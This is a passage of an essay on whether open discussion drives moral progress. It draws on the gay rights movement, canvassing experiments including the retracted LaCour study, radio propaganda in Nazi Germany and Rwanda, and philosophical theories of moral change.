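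Rauch's main example is Franklin Kameny, an astronomer whom the US Army Map Service fired in 1957 for being gay. Kameny lost every appeal, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his case. In 1965 he led some of the first gay rights demonstrations, outside the White House and Independence Hall. He ran for Congress in 1971 and lost. But he and others kept arguing with psychiatrists, officials and clergymen, and Rauch thinks that prominent opponents helped them by giving them something to answer. He also thinks that most hatred of gay people rested on false beliefs, such as that they molested and recruited children, and that public scrutiny discredited these beliefs.

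Scientists also tested the claim that homosexuality was a mental disorder. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which she gave personality tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men, none of them psychiatric patients. Experts who read the results could not tell which men were gay. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973.

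Kameny once said that if he and society disagreed, he would take a second look, and that if they still disagreed, "I am right and society is wrong". Many eugenicists could have said the same. Rauch answers that a society needs only a few people like Kameny if it also has a good system for testing what they say.

Rauch also argues that laws against hateful speech result from toleration rather than cause it, because a minority rarely gets such protection until most people already support it. Other countries' history fits this, but it also weakens his case. Norway banned hateful speech against gay people in 1981, Denmark in 1987 and the Netherlands in 1992. Denmark then became the first country to register same-sex partnerships, in 1989, and the Netherlands the first to allow same-sex marriage, in 2001. The bans may not have caused these reforms, but they evidently did not prevent them.

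The case for protecting gay people's own speech is stronger. In 1954 the US Post Office refused to deliver an issue of *ONE*, an early gay magazine, because it considered the issue obscene. The Supreme Court overruled the Post Office in 1958, and without that decision campaigners would have found it much harder to reach each other. Russia, by contrast, banned "propaganda" for homosexuality aimed at minors in 2013. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Russians who said society should accept homosexuality fell from 20% in 2007 to 14% in 2019, while the American share rose from 49% to 72%. Russian acceptance had already fallen to 16% by the spring of 2013, before the ban, so although these figures are consistent with suppression preventing moral change, the ban may have been as much a result of intolerance as a cause of it.

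*Free Speech Isn't Free*, an article in The Atlantic, agrees with Rauch about gay rights but objects that free speech also does much harm, and that nothing guarantees the good will outweigh it. Gay people lived through decades of hostile propaganda before opinion turned. The article also gives a reason to distrust bans. American courts began protecting hateful speech in the 1960s because Southern governments were trying to criminalise civil rights advocacy.

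### Other explanations for the change

Support for same-sex marriage rose partly because younger people replaced older ones. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported it, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. But everyone in the older group was at least 25 in 1996, when only 27% of all adults were in favour, so many of them must have changed their minds. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that people changing their minds accounted for most of the rise in support between 1988 and 2010.

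Personal contact is another possible cause. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 2013 why they had switched to supporting same-sex marriage, 32% said they knew someone gay, and 25% said they had become more open or had thought about it more. However, people can be wrong about their own reasons, and gay people are more likely to come out to friends who already seem tolerant.

Experiments on contact between groups give mixed results. *Has intergroup contact delivered* (Lowe 2024) discusses an earlier review of 27 such experiments, in which contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average), a substantial effect if accurate. But the less precise experiments reported the largest effects, which suggests that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. In the three studies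 that had published an analysis plan in advance, the average effect was only 0.016 standard deviations.

Contact is also hard to separate from discussion, because having a gay colleague can't change people's minds until they know the colleague is gay. Coming out is a kind of speech, and for a long time people could lose their jobs for it. But it is closer to testimony than to the contest of arguments that Mill described.

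Courts seem to have had less direct influence on opinion. In June 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Gallup found 60% support the month before, 58% the month after and 61% a year later. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed people before and after the ruling and found that it raised their estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage but did not change their own attitudes. Such a ruling might therefore reduce pluralistic ignorance even if it persuades nobody.

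State laws may have mattered more. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues studied about a million responses to tests of antigay bias. Bias was already declining before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterwards. In states that had not legalised it themselves, bias increased after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. A law may strengthen a change already under way if local people have come to accept it, while a ruling from an outside court can provoke a backlash.

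### Experiments on persuasion

In December 2014, *Science* published a study that seemed to be excellent evidence that conversation changes moral views. Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a political scientist, reported that a short doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser could turn opponents of same-sex marriage into supporters. Newspapers covered the study widely, and campaigners began to copy its method.

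Two other graduate students, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, wanted to run a similar study but could not work out how LaCour had managed his, and they then examined his data. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, showed that the participants' starting opinions were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey, and that the later changes looked like computer-generated noise. McNutt (2015), in *Editorial retraction*, explained that the journal was withdrawing the paper because LaCour had misdescribed his payments to participants and his funding, and had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

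Open criticism exposed this error in about five months, much faster than it exposed the errors of eugenics, because the data were published and anyone could check them. But Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) reports Broockman's view that criticising published research still has many downsides.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) then carried out a real experiment on prejudice against transgender people in Miami-Dade County, Florida, where voters had repealed a gay rights law by more than two to one in 1977 after a campaign led by the singer Anita Bryant. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that did not mention canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 who answered to receive a visit about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 of them came to the door.

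The 56 canvassers, 15 of whom were transgender, showed voters a video with arguments on both sides. They asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Afterwards, voters rated transgender people about ten points more warmly on a 100-point scale than the recycling group did, and the effect on prejudice was still there three months later. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay people warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

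The conversations also made voters more supportive of a law against discrimination, but only once the survey included a definition of "transgender". The researchers then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups but remained higher among the voters who had talked about transgender people, and the advertisement's effect had faded by the final survey.

Later experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three, involving 6,869 voters in seven places. The first was about unauthorised immigrants and randomly assigned households to different kinds of conversation. Canvassers corrected misconceptions and gave arguments to some voters, and with others they also exchanged personal stories and avoided judging what the voter said. Arguments alone had no detectable effect,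 but the conversations that included stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, an effect that lasted at least four months. Voters who had these conversations strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies, compared with 29% for voters who had talked about something else.

An effect of 0.08 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had exchanged stories would have the more inclusive attitude about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two experiments on attitudes towards transgender people produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04, the second by telephone. The equivalent effect in the Miami study was 0.16.

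The failure of argument alone is some evidence against Mill's view, although a five-minute doorstep conversation is not a fair test of a debate that lasts for years. The result fits Elizabeth Anderson's view that testimony changed people's minds about slavery when argument did not. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tried to separate the effects of different uses of stories, and found the best support for hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. Such stories supply the knowledge that many white Americans lacked in 1966, when a pollster asked them to imagine themselves in Black people's position. The storyteller does not have to resemble the listener, since Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) combined eight experiments and found that canvassers who shared a voter's demographic background were not meaningfully more persuasive.

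The effects of such conversations do not always last. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) tested similar conversations about racism and prisons. Attitudes had changed a week later, but the effects were limited after people heard an opposing message and at six months. Ordinary political campaigning has even less effect. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of its effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero.

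These studies show that conversation can change moral views, but not that it improves them. The canvassers all represented one side, and the researchers counted movement towards that side as success. A canvasser doesn't have to be right to use this method, and an opponent of immigration could also listen politely and tell a moving story.

### What students eat after a class on meat

In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether philosophical discussion changes behaviour. They assigned 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion class.

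In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A second study, with three more classes, again found that students bought less meat afterwards.

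Receipts are better evidence than people's own reports of what they eat, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed from the start. But the researchers could not separate the effects of the article, the video and the discussion. The article argued for vegetarianism, so students did not hear both sides equally. The receipts also leave out what students ate elsewhere.

People can also accept a moral argument without acting on it. In an earlier survey of American professors by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The two groups differed much less in what they ate. At their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat, as had 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

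### When discussion makes people more extreme

Discussion between people who already agree tends to strengthen their views. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups with others from their own city, they freely discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions and the Colorado Springs groups generally became more conservative, even in the opinions people gave privately afterwards. Since the two cities moved in opposite directions, at least one of them must have moved away from the truth.

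Mixed groups with balanced information do better. In 2019 James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues invited a representative sample of more than 500 American voters to spend a long weekend near Dallas. The participants read arguments for and against policies, discussed them in moderated small groups, and questioned experts. The share of Republican participants who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. The event was closer to what Mill had in mind than a canvasser's visit is, but it required careful organisation that public debate seldom has.

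Discussion can also revive old grievances. Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied a radio soap opera about reconciliation in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed conflict was still going on. In some areas, a talk show followed the soap opera and encouraged listeners to discuss it. People in those areas talked more, but they were also less tolerant and less willing to help members of groups they disliked.

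### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Speech can spread evil as well as correct it, and some of the best evidence comes from radio. Researchers can compare places with good and bad reception because reception depends on hills and distance from the transmitter, which have little to do with politics.

Maja Adena and colleagues used this method in 2015 to study support for the Nazis. From 1929 to 1932, the German government controlled political news on the radio and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio, and by the election five weeks later the effect had reversed. Under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. The Nazis' antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had been strong for centuries, and backfired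 where it had been weak.

One side controlled broadcasting both before and after 1933, so neither period tested open debate. The study shows that a broadcasting monopoly can shift opinion in either direction. It also gives some support for restricting dangerous movements, since keeping the Nazis off the air seems to have slowed them. But the restriction depended on a state monopoly, which the Nazis took over as soon as they gained power.

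Germany had fairly open debate in newspapers, meetings and clubs, though not on the radio, and the Nazis still won 37% of the vote in July 1932. Open debate did not stop them, although it may not have made them popular either. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert studied hundreds of Hitler's public speeches between 1927 and 1933 and found that the speeches had almost no effect on the vote, except in the short, one-sided campaign before the presidential run-off of 1932. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs and societies. Choirs and bowling clubs gave people places to talk, and Nazi members used them to recruit.

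In Rwanda, the private radio station RTLM broadcast hatred of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide, in which Hutu extremists organised the murder of at least half a million people. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with and without reception and estimated in 2014 that the station caused about 10% of the participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators.

Other researchers doubt that radio mattered so much. Gordon Danning questioned whether estimated reception is a good measure of who was listening. Scott Straus interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most described pressure from other men in their community, not the influence of broadcasts. The perpetrators had reasons to misremember, but their accounts are partly compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, in which 90% of the violence had causes other than radio.

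The radio station RTLM began in 1993, when Rwanda was allowing more independent media, so greater freedom of speech helped the extremists start it. But by the time of the genocide there was no open debate. Soldiers and militias were killing opposition politicians and journalists, so nobody could safely argue against the station's calls to murder. The case supports Mill's exception for speech to an angry mob more than it counts against his general argument.

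Radio can also encourage people to behave better without much changing their personal beliefs. In an earlier experiment in Rwanda, Paluck had some groups listen for a year to a soap opera about two communities in conflict, while others listened to one about health. Those who heard the first became more willing to trust and cooperate, and their ideas of what others considered acceptable shifted, but their personal beliefs hardly changed.

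### Theories of what drives moral progress

Most recent theories give discussion a smaller role than Mill did. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved to extend moral concern to outsiders in some conditions but not others. People tend to exclude outsiders who seem to threaten disease, violence or competition for scarce food, and can be more inclusive when life is safe and prosperous. Progress therefore depends on security, health and working institutions, and people can lose it when conditions get worse or when a demagogue persuades them that outsiders are dangerous.

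Buchanan and Powell's theory explains why RTLM's warnings about Tutsi attacks were useful to the organisers of the genocide, and why Nazi support grew so quickly during the Depression. It explains eugenics less well. Sweden in the 1950s was one of the safest and richest countries in the world, yet it still sterilised people whom officials considered unfit. Buchanan and Powell could say that security makes inclusion possible without guaranteeing it, but the theory would then predict less.

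In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer puts more weight on institutions and material change than on individual insight. On this kind of view, societies improve when their institutions reward cooperation and preserve what earlier generations learned. Most people in Britain today reject slavery without having studied an argument against it, because they grew up in a country that had already abolished it. But institutions can preserve errors just as well. Philadelphia's Quakers belonged to a stable institution that kept slaveholding acceptable for almost a century.

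In 2021 Michael Klenk and Sauer argued that people have much less control over their moral judgements than many theories of moral progress require. Those theories assume that individuals can notice and correct their own biases. If Klenk and Sauer are right, telling people to think harder about whether they are making a moral mistake will not achieve much.

One reply is that people don't have to correct themselves if others can correct them. The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people are poor at finding faults in their own reasoning but fairly good at finding them in other people's. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, compared with about 75% of groups. But anyone who sees the solution to that puzzle can recognise that it is correct, and moral questions rarely have solutions like that. The groups in Colorado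 also show what can happen when everyone has the same bias.

Philip Kitcher, in *Moral Progress* (2021), gives discussion a larger role, but only if everyone affected by a practice takes part, uses the best available information, and is willing to look for an outcome they can all live with. The American debate about same-sex marriage met these conditions far better in 2010 than in 1960, when most gay people could not safely take part.

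These theories differ mainly in emphasis. Secure and prosperous bystanders may be more willing to listen, testimony gives them something to think about, and institutions can keep a change from depending on each generation's judgement. According to Omar Wasow's work on protest, people also have to get an issue into the news before most others will discuss it.

### Judging the past by present values

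To say that discussion improved moral views, one has to know which views are better, and people usually decide this by their own values.

A simple model shows how strongly this can make random drift look like progress. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation reverses its parents' answers to 10% of them at random. On average, people then agree with their ancestors n generations back on a share (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2 of the questions. That is 90% for parents, 82% for grandparents, about 76% for great-grandparents and about 55% for ancestors ten generations back. Every generation would see its ancestors' views moving steadily towards the truth, even though the changes were random.

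Real history differs from this model in some ways. Random drift would restore slavery about as often as it abolished it, and would not lead separate societies to the same conclusions. Nearly every country has abolished legal slavery, and few have brought it back. But countries influence one another, and Britain pressed others to abolish slavery, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had decided independently.

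Another answer is to look for errors that do not depend on present values. The claims that gay men were all mentally ill and that Black children had equal schools were false by anyone's standards. Where a moral view rested on such a claim, people at the time could have recognised a reason to abandon it. This answer does not help with disagreements among people who accept the same facts.

One can also ask people who have lived under both arrangements which they prefer. Very few people who escaped slavery wanted to return to it, but many former owners wanted it back. Anyone who prefers the former slaves' judgement assumes that their interests count at least as much as the owners'. This is a moral assumption, but it is much weaker than the whole of modern morality, and the Quakers who wrote the Germantown protest already held it in 1688.

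Anderson and Kitcher suggest judging a change in moral views by how people came to change their minds. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it came from hearing people the earlier view had excluded, or from correcting a known bias, than if it came from fear or from propaganda that nobody could answer. By this standard, the growth of antisemitism under Nazi radio was not moral learning, even though most people's views had changed.

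The idea that one should hear the other side before judging is much older than liberalism, and Aristotle followed it when he set out the case against slavery. This weakens the objection that valuing inclusion is itself a modern liberal preference. Inclusion is therefore a less circular standard than agreement with our own opinions, though it cannot prove that a change in moral views was right.

The recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage shows how hard the standard is to apply. If Republicans changed their minds because they had learned new facts or heard from people who had been left out of the earlier debate, the fall might be a correction. If they were mainly following their party's leaders, it would be poor evidence about marriage, and so would any part of the earlier rise in support that happened the same way. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders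 were attacking diversity programmes, but it does not ask people in its polls why they changed their minds.
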